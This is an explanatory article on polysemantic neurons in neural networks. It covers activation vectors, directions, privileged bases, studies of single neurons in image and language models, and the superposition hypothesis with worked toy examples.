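# Polysemantic neurons, and whether neurons, groups of neurons or directions are the basic units of neural networks

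## Neurons, activation vectors and directions

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds strongly to several unrelated kinds of input, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Each layer of the network uses simple arithmetic to turn one list of numbers into another, and training adjusts the weights in that arithmetic, often billions of them, until the final output is useful. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal computations. Nobody assigns a job to any single neuron, so researchers in this field have to inspect the network's parts to find out what they do, and the neuron was the obvious part to begin with.

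Because polysemantic neurons stand for more than one concept, labelling neurons and tracing their connections is not enough to explain a network. Some researchers now look for the basic unit in small groups of neurons, and many look for it in "directions" that involve a whole layer. Others doubt that either is the basic unit, and results from 2026 have given new support to researchers who continued to favour single neurons. Understanding this dispute requires knowing what a neuron computes and what a direction is.

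### What a neuron computes

Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind language models such as those in ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers alternate in adding to these numbers. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, while MLP layers, which contain the neurons, work on each token separately.

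Write h for the residual stream at one token. Neuron i has its own list of weights wᵢ, as long as h, and a constant bᵢ. Its activation is

aᵢ = σ(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

The dot product wᵢ · h is a weighted sum, found by multiplying each entry of h by the matching weight and adding up the results. It is large when h resembles the pattern in the weights. The symbol σ stands for a fixed nonlinear function. The simplest is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative numbers into zero. Each neuron also has a list of output weights uᵢ, and the layer adds a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … (plus a constant) to the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the whole step in matrix form as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, and note that a layer typically has far more neurons than h has entries. Many recent models, including Meta's Llama 3, use gated MLPs. Each neuron in a gated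 MLP computes two weighted sums, passes one through the nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other, so its activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial list of numbers and everything the attention and MLP layers have added so far.

### Activation vectors and directions

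When a network processes a token, the list of activations of all the neurons in a layer is called an activation vector. We can think of this vector as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. With two neurons, the space is a plane, where the first activation is the point's horizontal position and the second is its vertical position. Nobody can picture the space for ten thousand neurons, but the arithmetic is the same.

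A direction in this space can be written as a list of weights, one per neuron, which by convention are scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Reading along a direction means taking the dot product of its weights with the activation vector. Each neuron is a direction, with weight 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others. Choosing between neurons and directions as the basic units therefore means choosing between these particular directions and all directions.

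The idea that concepts lie along directions is older than the transformer. In word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, researchers found that taking the list for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if one direction carried gender and another royalty. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each concept has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. The concepts themselves can be complicated functions of the input, as long as they combine in this simple way. Neurons in the next layer can easily detect a concept stored like this, since they already compute weighted sums of the activations.

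### Two neurons and two concepts

Suppose a layer has two neurons and, for now, no nonlinear function. Concept A lies along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and concept B along (1, −1)/√2. An input with only A at strength 1 gives activations of about 0.71 and 0.71, and one with only B at strength 1 gives about 0.71 and −0.71.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading along A | Reading along B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
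| A at strength 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| B at strength 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| A at 2 and B at 0.5 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 2 | 0.5 |

Neuron 1 has an activation of 0.71 for either of the two unrelated concepts, so its activation alone doesn't show which one is present. But the concepts' directions are at right angles, so the amount of each concept can be calculated exactly with its own weighted sum of the two neurons' activations, even when both concepts are present in different amounts.

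Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the same construction, which they describe as a 45° rotation of a code that had one concept per neuron. Rotating back restores the original code. They conclude that polysemantic responses depend on the coordinate system, whereas the angles between the concepts' directions do not. A popular explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, but this example has a polysemantic neuron with only two concepts in two dimensions. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), polysemantic responses should be expected wherever nothing ties concepts to the axes, even when a layer has enough dimensions for every concept.

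### Why the nonlinearity singles out the neuron axes

With the ReLU restored, concept A passes through unchanged because both of its activations are positive. Concept B changes from (0.71, −0.71) to (0.71, 0) because the ReLU sets the negative coordinate to zero. The resulting vector has a projection of 0.5 onto each concept's direction. An input with A and B both present at half strength produces the same vector, so no later layer can distinguish it from B alone at full strength.

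If the concepts had lain along the neuron axes, with A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1), the same ReLU would have left both unchanged. The function acts on each neuron's number separately, so how a concept lines up with the neurons matters, and rotating the space before the ReLU can now change the result. Elhage and colleagues use the term "privileged basis" for a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from other directions, and they reserve the word "neuron" for such axes.

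A privileged basis encourages concepts to align with neurons, but they need not. Suppose each neuron in the example has a constant of 1 added before the ReLU. Concept B then becomes (1.71, 0.29), with no negative values. Both concepts can still be read perfectly along their slanted directions, and neuron 1 is as polysemantic as before. The drawback is that the ReLU now leaves these inputs unchanged. Elhage and colleagues point out that, in general, a privileged basis does not guarantee alignment and only makes it sensible to ask whether a single neuron has a meaning.

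An MLP layer's activations have a privileged basis, but its outputs do not. The output weights mix the activations into the residual stream, where no function acts on one coordinate at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress this distinction in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* because earlier comparisons between neurons and learned directions had used the outputs instead of the activations.

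### The residual stream has no such axes, or almost none

The argument about the residual stream is based on symmetry. Every layer takes its input from the stream through one weight matrix and adds its output through another. If we rotate the stream and build the opposite rotation into every matrix that takes input from it, the network computes the same output, even though the numbers in the coordinates are different. The normalisation steps between layers could in principle break this symmetry, but *ARO* (2026) shows that RMSNorm, a common one, does not, because it only rescales the whole vector by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't change. The same rotation has to be applied throughout the network, from the input embeddings to the final output matrix.

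In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied random rotations to a trained transformer with this kind of normalisation. Its test loss (average prediction error) was about 3.02, and the rotations changed it by far less than the difference between two training runs with different random starting points.

They ran the test, though, because Tim Dettmers had reported that certain coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. The three researchers found the same in a model of 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates out of 1,280. If the axes were arbitrary, large values should spread evenly over all of them. The team ruled out the normalisation step as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding error, and tentatively attributed the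 outliers to Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam scales the step for each weight by that weight's own history of gradients, so its updates depend on the coordinates used to represent the weights.

Later work fits that diagnosis. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reproduced the outliers in a model of 12 million parameters and found that they did not appear when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, started pairs of transformers that computed the same function but had rotated weights inside their attention heads. The two copies stayed together under plain gradient descent, but Adam separated them at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention patterns differed by 56%. Because Singh tested attention heads, the experiment supports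 Adam as the mechanism in the residual stream but does not measure its effect there. A few outlier coordinates also don't show that each coordinate represents a concept, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that transformers forced to use rotated streams during training performed as well as ordinary ones. Neurons are therefore not candidate units in the residual stream in the way they are inside an MLP layer, and anyone looking for concepts in the stream has to look for directions or something more complicated.

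### Polysemantic, monosemantic, and the trouble with "feature"

A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to several unrelated kinds of input, while a monosemantic neuron responds strongly to only one. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives a similar definition and distinguishes polysemanticity from the related concept of superposition. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic only if its activation is large for two distinct concepts and changing that activation also alters the model's behaviour with respect to both. As an example of a neuron that one could label with confidence, they describe one that is strongly active at the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when an experimenter manipulates it.

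Both definitions depend on a human judgement about which inputs are unrelated. For example, people could disagree about whether a neuron that responds to cats and dogs is polysemantic or a pet detector.

Researchers do not agree on what the word "feature" means. "Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al., 2022) considers three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which would make a mixture of cat and car as good a feature as cat. The second counts only properties that humans understand, which would exclude a chemical structure that nobody has yet described, even though a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on it. Elhage and colleagues adopt the third, without much attachment. It defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They concede that this is slightly circular. It is also a little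 odd, because their paper did the most to move attention from neurons to directions, yet it explains what a direction represents by referring to the neurons of an imaginary larger network.

The word "feature" has since taken on more meanings. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list four things it is used for: individual neurons, linear directions, the learned units of a sparse autoencoder, and the nodes of a circuit. They attribute the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts, while *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word for a unit of a sparse autoencoder, whether or not it matches a human concept.

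*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies a distinction that philosophers have long used for mental representation. The content of a representation is the thing in the world that it is about, such as a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. Its vehicle is the internal component that carries that content. Interpretability papers use "feature" for both. The content sense is more useful here, because defining features as directions assumes that directions are the basic unit. If a feature is instead a property of the input that the network is supposed to represent, then neurons, groups of neurons and directions are all candidates for the vehicle, and experiments can help decide between them. The learned units of a sparse autoencoder then need a separate name, usually "latents".

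### How researchers test a candidate unit

A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that tries to predict from a layer's activations whether the input has some property. Ablation sets a unit's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, to see how the output changes. Steering raises or lowers a unit's activation to change the output in a chosen way. A circuit is a small set of units and connections that accounts for one behaviour of the network. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct activation vectors from a few active latents out of a much larger set. Each latent has its own direction.

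Some of these tools support stronger claims than others. A successful probe shows that the activations contain certain information, but not that the network uses it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of BERT, an older language model from Google. A linear probe can predict a word's part of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy, but when Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed the information that such probes rely on, BERT's ability to predict words hardly changed.

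## What researchers found when they examined single neurons

Researchers usually find out what a neuron does by running many inputs through the network, keeping the few that activate the neuron most, and looking for what those inputs have in common. The method requires no theory of how the network works, and most of what researchers know about polysemantic neurons began with it. But a person or another model has to decide whether the selected inputs belong together, and these inputs are a very small sample of everything the neuron responds to.

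### Observations from 2013 to 2024

The early studies examined networks that are small or old, and most of their methods now have newer versions, but researchers still widely cite their examples.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) asked whether individual neurons deserve special attention. They studied image classifiers, including AlexNet, which classifies photographs, and some networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For neuron i, they searched images that the network had not trained on for those with the largest value of φ(x) · eᵢ, where φ(x) is the layer's activation vector on image x and eᵢ is the neuron's axis. This product is the neuron's activation. They then replaced eᵢ with a random direction v and searched again.

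Searches using single neurons and searches using random directions both produced groups of images that looked alike. In the digit network, one neuron picked out digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference in quality between the two sets of groups, and concluded that the meaningful information lies in the space of activations as a whole and not in individual units.

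They judged this by eye from rows of images and gave no scores. A random direction might also look meaningful even if the network doesn't use it. If similar images have similar activation vectors, the images furthest along almost any direction will resemble one another. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) measured interpretability in AlexNet and reports that randomly rotating the axes made the units significantly less interpretable.

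Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on the concepts used to describe it. Szegedy and colleagues were not looking for polysemantic neurons, but the images that most activated one of the neurons they examined were a mixture of 0s, 5s and 6s. Anyone who expected neurons to detect digits would have to call it polysemantic, though it has a single meaning if described as a detector of round strokes.

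Seven years later, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) took a more favourable view of neurons in *Zoom In*. After studying them one at a time for thousands of hours, they believed that the typical neuron is understandable. Their examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier. For a family of neurons that respond to curves, they used several kinds of evidence besides the images that activated each neuron most. They generated images from scratch by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise a neuron's activation, a technique known as feature visualisation, and drew artificial curves at many angles. When they rotated the images that activated one neuron, its activation fell while that of the neuron for the next orientation rose. They also examined the weights leading into and out of the neurons, and finally set weights by hand to build curve detectors that behaved much like the learned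 ones.

Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation is evidence against the idea that it detects something cat faces and car fronts share, such as two round shapes side by side. The procedure puts into an image only what raises the neuron's activation, and the images contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not a shape common to cats and cars.

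Olah and colleagues distinguish polysemantic neurons from neurons that respond to several versions of one thing. For example, some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to dog heads facing either left or right. Earlier layers detect the two orientations along separate paths, and these later neurons combine them. The neurons still represent only one concept, so counting different-looking inputs would wrongly label them polysemantic.

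Of the evidence Olah and colleagues gave, the weights depend least on the choice of images. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, one neuron detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no comparable car detector, and the weights spread the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect other things, especially dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs before it mixed them, so the mixture cannot be the result of confusing the two. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that the network saves neurons by using the same ones for different features, and called the phenomenon superposition.

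"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" reports that neural networks often contain polysemantic neurons, but it doesn't count them. It explains that even a moderate number would make circuits harder to trace. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which researchers can't consider separately.

Researchers found something similar in language models. In 2020 Mor Geva and colleagues took a sample of neurons from a small transformer, collected the pieces of text that activated each one most, and had people note the recurring patterns. They found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. Two patterns can belong to one concept, such as text ending in a month and text ending in a year, so the average number of unrelated meanings per neuron may be lower.

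### Scoring 307,200 neurons

People cannot inspect every neuron of a large model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2. GPT-4 received text excerpts marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. It then used the explanation alone to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of a text. Each explanation's score is essentially the correlation between predicted and real activations, so 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means no relation.

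OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but acknowledged that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, reports an average score of 0.15 and lower scores in deeper layers.

Only 5,203 of the neurons, or 1.7%, reportedly had explanations that captured more than half of the variance in their activations. The announcement does not include this number, but it fits the other data. Half the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71, and *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the work by the research group Bau Lab, reports that roughly 98.5% of neurons scored below 0.718, which leaves about 1.5% at or above it.

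The other 98% are not necessarily polysemantic, because a low score means only that nobody has a good short description of the neuron yet. A neuron can score badly because it has several meanings that don't fit in a short phrase, or because it has a single meaning that people have no word for. The team listed both possibilities among the limits of the method. Some low scores were also due to poor explanations. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote, and they improved when GPT-4 had to think of counterexamples and revise its text.

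Bills and colleagues also looked for directions that were easier to explain than neurons. They started with random directions in one layer. GPT-4 explained each direction, then an optimiser adjusted the direction's weights so that its activations agreed better with GPT-4's predictions, and the two steps were repeated. According to Bau Lab, the final directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer.

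The comparison favors the directions, because the procedure tuned each one to raise the same score the team used to judge it, and the neurons were not tuned this way. Still, the result goes beyond that of Szegedy and colleagues, whose random directions only matched the neurons. GPT-2 XL has directions that short phrases describe far better than they describe the typical neuron, and choosing directions at random would probably miss them.

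### More neurons with odd combinations

The best-known later examples come from ResNet-50, another image classifier, in the work of Dreyer and colleagues. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, describe three of these neurons, all from the network's penultimate layer:

| Neuron | Inputs with strong responses |
|---|---|
| 1929 | lipstick, wild boars |
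| 696 | hedge mazes, toy-sized terriers |
| 1506 | clock faces, tall ground-walking birds, combination locks |

Even here, the number of meanings is uncertain. A clock face and a combination lock both have a round dial with marks around the edge, so neuron 1506 may have two meanings rather than three. It is harder to find a feature that lipstick and wild boars share.

*PURE* (2024), by Dreyer and colleagues, splits polysemantic neurons into purer units by finding the circuits in earlier layers that lead to each kind of response. If boars and lipstick activate neuron 1929 through different circuits, the network processes them separately, and the neuron's two meanings do not depend only on how people sort pictures.

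*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) extended the automated approach to neurons with several meanings. In this system, cooperating AI agents break a neuron's activations into small semantic components, sort these into clusters, and revise the explanation of each cluster by checking it against the neuron's real activations. The explanations predict activations significantly better than those a model writes in a single pass, and Liu and colleagues report previously hidden polysemanticity. Some improvement is to be expected, though, because several descriptions can fit almost any pattern more closely than one can. The better predictions are good evidence that one description was not enough, but weaker evidence that the several descriptions are unrelated to one another.

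### What the strongest activations leave out

The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can make it look simpler than it is. Oikarinen and Weng found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that the highest activations account for only a very small part of a neuron's causal effect, and that lower activations often come from very different inputs.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. The first checked whether a neuron activated on all the texts that refer to the concept in its explanation and on no others. The second checked whether intervening on the neuron changed how the model handled that concept. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates on the first test and showed little or no causal effect on the second. Some of these neurons therefore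 did not reliably detect the concepts they were labeled with.

The choice of texts can also make a neuron look simpler than it is. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most activated a given neuron, separately for each dataset. The sentences from one dataset seemed to share a clear theme, but those from another seemed to share a different and equally clear one.

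The illusion arises partly because any ordinary text collection covers a narrow slice of possible English. If a neuron responds to a broad, untidy mixture of things, its top sentences in a collection of website questions will come from one part of the mixture, and its top sentences in a collection of novels will come from another. Two researchers could each report that the neuron is monosemantic and disagree about what it means. Bolukbasi and colleagues also traced the illusion to the geometry of BERT's representations, and they found it for linear combinations of neurons as well. Studying directions instead of neurons therefore does not remove the problem, and a direction that seems to have a single meaning on one dataset still needs to be checked on another.

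These errors all make neurons look less polysemantic than they are. A count of polysemantic neurons based on top activations from one dataset will miss those whose other meanings appear at weaker activations or in other kinds of text.

### A polysemanticity index with a chance baseline

Observers can also make the opposite error and find several meanings where there is only one, or only noise. Gupta and Kumar (2025) tried to guard against this with a polysemanticity score that accounts for chance, described in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. They studied channels in the last two stages of ResNet-50. A channel is a neuron that the network applies at every position in the image.

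For each channel, Gupta and Kumar take the 50 image patches with the highest activations. They convert every patch into a list of numbers with CLIP, a separate model that places pictures and text in one shared space, and an algorithm then sorts the 50 patches into two to five clusters. The index combines three scores:

- S is high when the clusters are compact and far apart.
- Q is high when the clusters match the class labels of the images from which the patches came.
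- D is high when each cluster fits one text description much better than the next-best description.

Gupta and Kumar compare each score with a distribution of scores that represents chance, and rescale it so that 0.5 means chance level and values near 1 mean a result far above it. The index is the product of the three rescaled scores:

PSI = Ŝ × Q̂ × D̂

A channel at chance level on all three gets 0.125, and only one that does well on all three comes close to 1.

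A randomly chosen channel from the later layers had a higher index than a randomly chosen chance result about 99 times out of 100. Channels in the last stage scored much higher than those in the stage before. Gupta and Kumar also edited images, replacing the patch that activated a channel most with a patch that matched one of its clusters. This raised the activation more than controls did, including random patches and patches that matched no cluster, so the patches in a cluster do cause the channel to activate.

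The baseline for S looks faulty, however. To simulate chance, Gupta and Kumar rotate all 50 patch vectors together. A rotation leaves every distance between them unchanged, and S depends only on those distances. The rotated patches should therefore form the same clusters with the same score, apart from small differences caused by the clustering algorithm's random starting points. A channel with clear clusters and one with none would both score near their own baselines, so telling them apart depends mostly on Q and D.

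Those two scores do not test whether a neuron's meanings are unrelated. A channel that detects dogs and responds most to two breeds would have a high index, even though most people would call it a dog detector, because its patches would split by breed, the split would match the class labels, and each cluster would have a clear name. The rise with depth has a similar weakness, because the last layers of a classifier are closest to the class labels, and Q is higher when clusters match those labels. Gupta and Kumar's index is useful for finding neurons whose top inputs fall into distinct, nameable groups, but a person still has to decide whether the groups belong together.

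### Words with two meanings

A neuron that responds to "bank" in a sentence about loans and in one about rivers appears to have two unrelated meanings, but it may only be detecting the word. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how much difference this makes.

Researchers chose 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct senses, using a collection of sentences in which people had marked the sense of each word. They then compared the activation vectors of MLP neurons for four kinds of sentence pair in nine transformers with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

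| Pair | Example | Similarity of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Same word, same sense | bank (money), bank (money) | highest |
| Same word, different sense | bank (money), bank (river) | second |
| Different word, same sense | bank (money), lender | third |
| Different word, different sense | bank (money), tree | lowest |

The order in the table held in all nine models, with a shared word making activations more alike than a shared meaning did. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for different words in the same sense. Ait Hou and Hwa divide this gap by the difference between the highest and lowest rows. In GPT-2 the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word itself has less effect in later layers but still has some.

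For each neuron and word, the researchers took the difference between the neuron's average activations for the word's two senses and divided it by the spread of those activations. They call a neuron sense-selective if the result is above 2 and sense-blind if it is below 0.5. Separately, and without using the sense labels, they picked out "form detectors", neurons that respond steadily to a given word and much more to it than to other words. In GPT-2, 67.3% of the form detectors were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective.

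The 67.3% is a share of the form detectors, not the share of polysemantic neurons that are really word detectors. The method of choosing form detectors also partly guarantees this figure, because a neuron qualifies by having a steady activation across all sentences with the word, whichever sense they use. A neuron with very different activations for the two senses would fail that test.

Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for neurons that detect a word's form, and reclassified between 6.5% and 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons that the score had flagged. They regard this as a lower bound because they adjusted only for the 50 strongest form detectors of each word. They also found that about 57% of the input pairs that activated flagged neurons shared a word form, but this figure does not apply to ordinary text because the inputs all contained words with several senses.

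To test causation, they ablated groups of 142 neurons and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Ablating the neurons selective for the second sense of each word raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Ablating sense-blind neurons made little difference to either. But ablating the neurons selective for the first sense raised perplexity on their own sentences by only 0.55, and ablating a random group lowered it by 0.64. The results are mixed and quite noisy, but they support a real difference between the groups.

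Researchers built sparse autoencoders largely to escape polysemantic neurons, but between 18% and 36% of the latents that were active on these words also failed to distinguish the senses. An autoencoder with four times as many latents did hardly any better. One latent responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it represents word form, but it responds to so many unrelated words that it can hardly be a detector of one form. Describing it as an unusually vague latent seems just as good.

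Whether a neuron that responds to the word "bank" is monosemantic depends on what counts as a feature. The presence of a particular word is a legitimate property of a text, and a language model has to detect it before it can determine the word's meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa object to treating such neurons as proof that the network has encoded two concepts in one neuron, though they do not deny that the neurons are useful.

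### What survives the checks

Even after accounting for these problems, some neurons have several unrelated meanings. The word-form problem doesn't affect image classifiers, because their inputs are pixels, and a neuron that responds to both lipstick and wild boars can't be detecting a shared word. In GPT-2, roughly nine in ten of the neurons labeled polysemantic kept that label after the correction, although a less cautious correction would remove it from more of them.

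None of the studies gives a reliable percentage of neurons that are polysemantic. Using only top activations from a single dataset makes the count too low, while shared words and fine distinctions between dog breeds raise it. Bills and colleagues' scores measure how well short explanations fit a neuron's activity, not how many neurons are polysemantic.

Most of the evidence also concerns what activates a neuron, not what the neuron then does, which matters under the stricter definition that Barez and colleagues use. The top images for neuron 4e:55 and the patch swaps in ResNet-50 don't test a neuron's effects. InceptionV1's car detector comes closest to settling the question in at least one case, because the weights carry a clean car signal from it into neurons that mainly detect dogs.

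## Superposition: more features than neurons

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which grew out of a suggestion by Olah and colleagues that InceptionV1 saves neurons by sharing them. It holds that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, and that the overlaps do little harm because most features are absent from most inputs. Under this hypothesis, polysemantic neurons are unavoidable because there are more features than axes, so no choice of axes can give each feature its own, unlike in the rotation example.

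### Room for extra directions

A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions that are all at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap of two directions is the dot product of their weights, which equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 at a right angle and 1 when the directions coincide. If we allow overlaps up to some small fixed size, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n.

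The overlaps can't all be zero. Welch showed in 1974 that among d directions in m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))) or more. For 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions this is 0.031, an angle of about 88°. Directions chosen at random typically overlap by about that much, although their closest pairs overlap more.

These overlaps cause interference, a false signal along one feature's direction when another feature is active. If the directions of A and B overlap by 0.03, an input containing only A at strength 1 produces a reading of 0.03 along B. That error is harmless on its own, but if 100 such features are active at once and their overlaps with B have random signs, the errors typically add up to about 0.3, which looks like B is weakly active. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time.

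Compressed sensing studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a short list of weighted sums when almost all the numbers are zero. Its results make superposition plausible, but they don't transfer directly to neural networks. Shi and colleagues explain that a method that searches for the active features needs a number of dimensions roughly proportional to the number active at once, while a fixed linear readout that must work for every combination needs nearly the square of that number. A neuron can't run such a search, because it only computes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function to it.

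### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example has two features, f₁ and f₂, each either 0 or 1, and a layer with a single dimension. The layer stores them in opposite directions as h = f₁ − f₂. A later layer estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h).

| Input | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only f₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only f₂ | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both features | 0 | 0 | 0 |

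The estimates are wrong only when both features are active, because they cancel and the input looks as if neither were active. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on 0.25% of inputs, which is 2.6% of the inputs with at least one active feature.

The alternative is to store f₁ perfectly and always guess 0 for f₂, which gives an average squared error of 0.05. Sharing the dimension reduces the error to 0.005, a tenth as much. The advantage disappears if each feature is active on half of all inputs.

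The ReLU is essential here because half of the variance of h comes from f₁ and half from f₂, so a linear readout can explain at most half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout explains about 95% of each feature's variance at a 5% activation rate, and more when the features are rarer. A linear probe could therefore score poorly on h even though a later layer can recover both features almost perfectly. As Shi and colleagues point out, a low probe score does not show that a feature is absent.

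Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart. Each pair has an overlap of −0.5, so when only one feature is active, the false signals for the other two are negative. A ReLU removes them, and recovery is exact. But if all three features are equally active, their directions sum to zero, which is the same result as an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

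### The toy model and its loss

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces arrangements like these on its own. Researchers don't have a list of the features in a real network, so the team trained small networks on artificial data in which each input is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, which sets how much an error on it adds to the loss. For instance, floppy ears would be an important feature in a classifier of dog breeds.

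The network compresses the n values into m hidden dimensions and then tries to rebuild them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over all inputs and features

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Its length is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it does not.

For comparison, the team also considered a network without the ReLU. Its loss behaves roughly like the sum of two terms:

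Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first term is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from interference. For two equally important features in one dimension, storing them in opposite directions gives a loss of 0 + 2, while dropping one gives 1 + 0. More generally, a linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions, so it keeps the m most important ones and ignores the rest.

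With the ReLU, on inputs where a single feature is active at strength 1, the interference term becomes Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)². Negative overlaps no longer add to the error, so two opposite features have no error on these inputs. A negative bias bⱼ can also remove the error from small positive overlaps, but it weakens the output for feature j when that feature is active.

Sparsity determines how often an input contains only one feature. With five features at 90% sparsity, about 80% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one. At zero sparsity, all five features are active on every input, and the solutions that work for one-feature inputs no longer work.

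### From perpendicular directions to a pentagon

When a network had only two dimensions for five features of different importance, it represented more of them as they became sparser. With no sparsity, it gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

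Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. The other pairs are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81, which the ReLU removes. When one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours each get a false reading of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 would cancel these false readings but also reduce the true reading to 0.69. Making every direction about 20% longer and the bias about −0.45 restores the true reading to 1 and keeps the neighbours at zero. But a feature at strength 0.5 would then give only 0.28, so the correction makes weak features look weaker than they are. Training produced a compromise, with a slightly negative bias and slightly longer directions.

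Larger networks with 20 features and five dimensions behaved similarly. As sparsity increased, the less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important ones kept their own dimensions the longest.

The change from one arrangement to another can be abrupt. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, and varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. That feature was either dropped, given the whole dimension, or stored opposite the first. Each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best arrangement changes where two curves cross. Tom McGrath of DeepMind then found an exact solution for a version without the bias. He found that some of the boundaries between arrangements are smooth, and that there is a fourth arrangement, in which two important and frequently active features have nearly the same weight and the network confuses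 them.

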